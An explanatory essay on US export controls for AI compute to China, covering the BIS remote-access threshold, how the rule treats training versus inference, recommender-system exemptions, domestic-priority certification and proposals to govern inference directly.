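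The threshold for a large amount is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or four GB200 racks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Four racks running Kimi K2.6 could generate about 1.7 million tokens per second on short requests, enough for some 48,000 answers at once. With 760 H100s, a developer could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. A medium-sized business could run its entire AI service below the threshold, but a company that wants to train a new leading model or serve a whole country would need more.

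BIS adds up the computing power at one data centre, or at several that are linked to share work. This makes the rule stricter for training than for inference. Ord points out that inference is much easier to spread across sites, because each request can go to a different one. A Chinese company that rented slightly less than the threshold at each of twenty unlinked sites would have about 15,000 H100-equivalents. That capacity would be nearly useless for one large training run, but could give more than 200 million people ten answers each per day. BIS might treat such an arrangement as evasion, and the data centre operators would risk losing their supply of chips.

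The rule's stated reasons cover "training or running" advanced models, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts for users and can run on the same chips. Someone therefore has to check what a Chinese customer is using the chips for. It is much easier for a data centre to record how many chips a customer uses than to tell whether those chips are ranking videos or running agents, especially if the customer encrypts its data.

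During a shortage, a government can also give its own buyers priority. Under the January policy, an exporter must certify that selling to China won't delay any American customer's order for use in the United States or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for Americans. The second condition covers an input that wasn't especially scarce, since memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 much more than logic did. An H200 for China uses 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, even if no other buyer wants the production line that makes its logic. The first condition covers memory indirectly, since a memory shortage would delay American orders.

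Giving domestic buyers priority would do little for most people who hit a usage cap. American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and they decide how many to use for research. At the assumed price, the H200s sold to China in the third quarter equaled about 8% of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025. That is a useful amount for one company but a very small share of the total. The policy would hurt China more than it helped American users, unless sales to China became much larger.

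Governments could instead regulate inference directly. Ord argues that scaling up inference could undermine rules based on training compute, because more inference can make up for less training. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in training. But he warns that a threshold that also covered inference would face serious problems, because it would depend on how someone uses a model as well as on the model itself. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 ways to govern inference have a commercial basis, meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but this doesn't show that they would work well as regulation. A second rater who checked seven of his 20 ratings agreed exactly on five. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models, since the state controls the machines and can falsify what they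 report. Rules on inference would therefore work against China mainly when a foreign cloud company runs the models, and controls on chips and memory remain the main way to limit what China runs at home.
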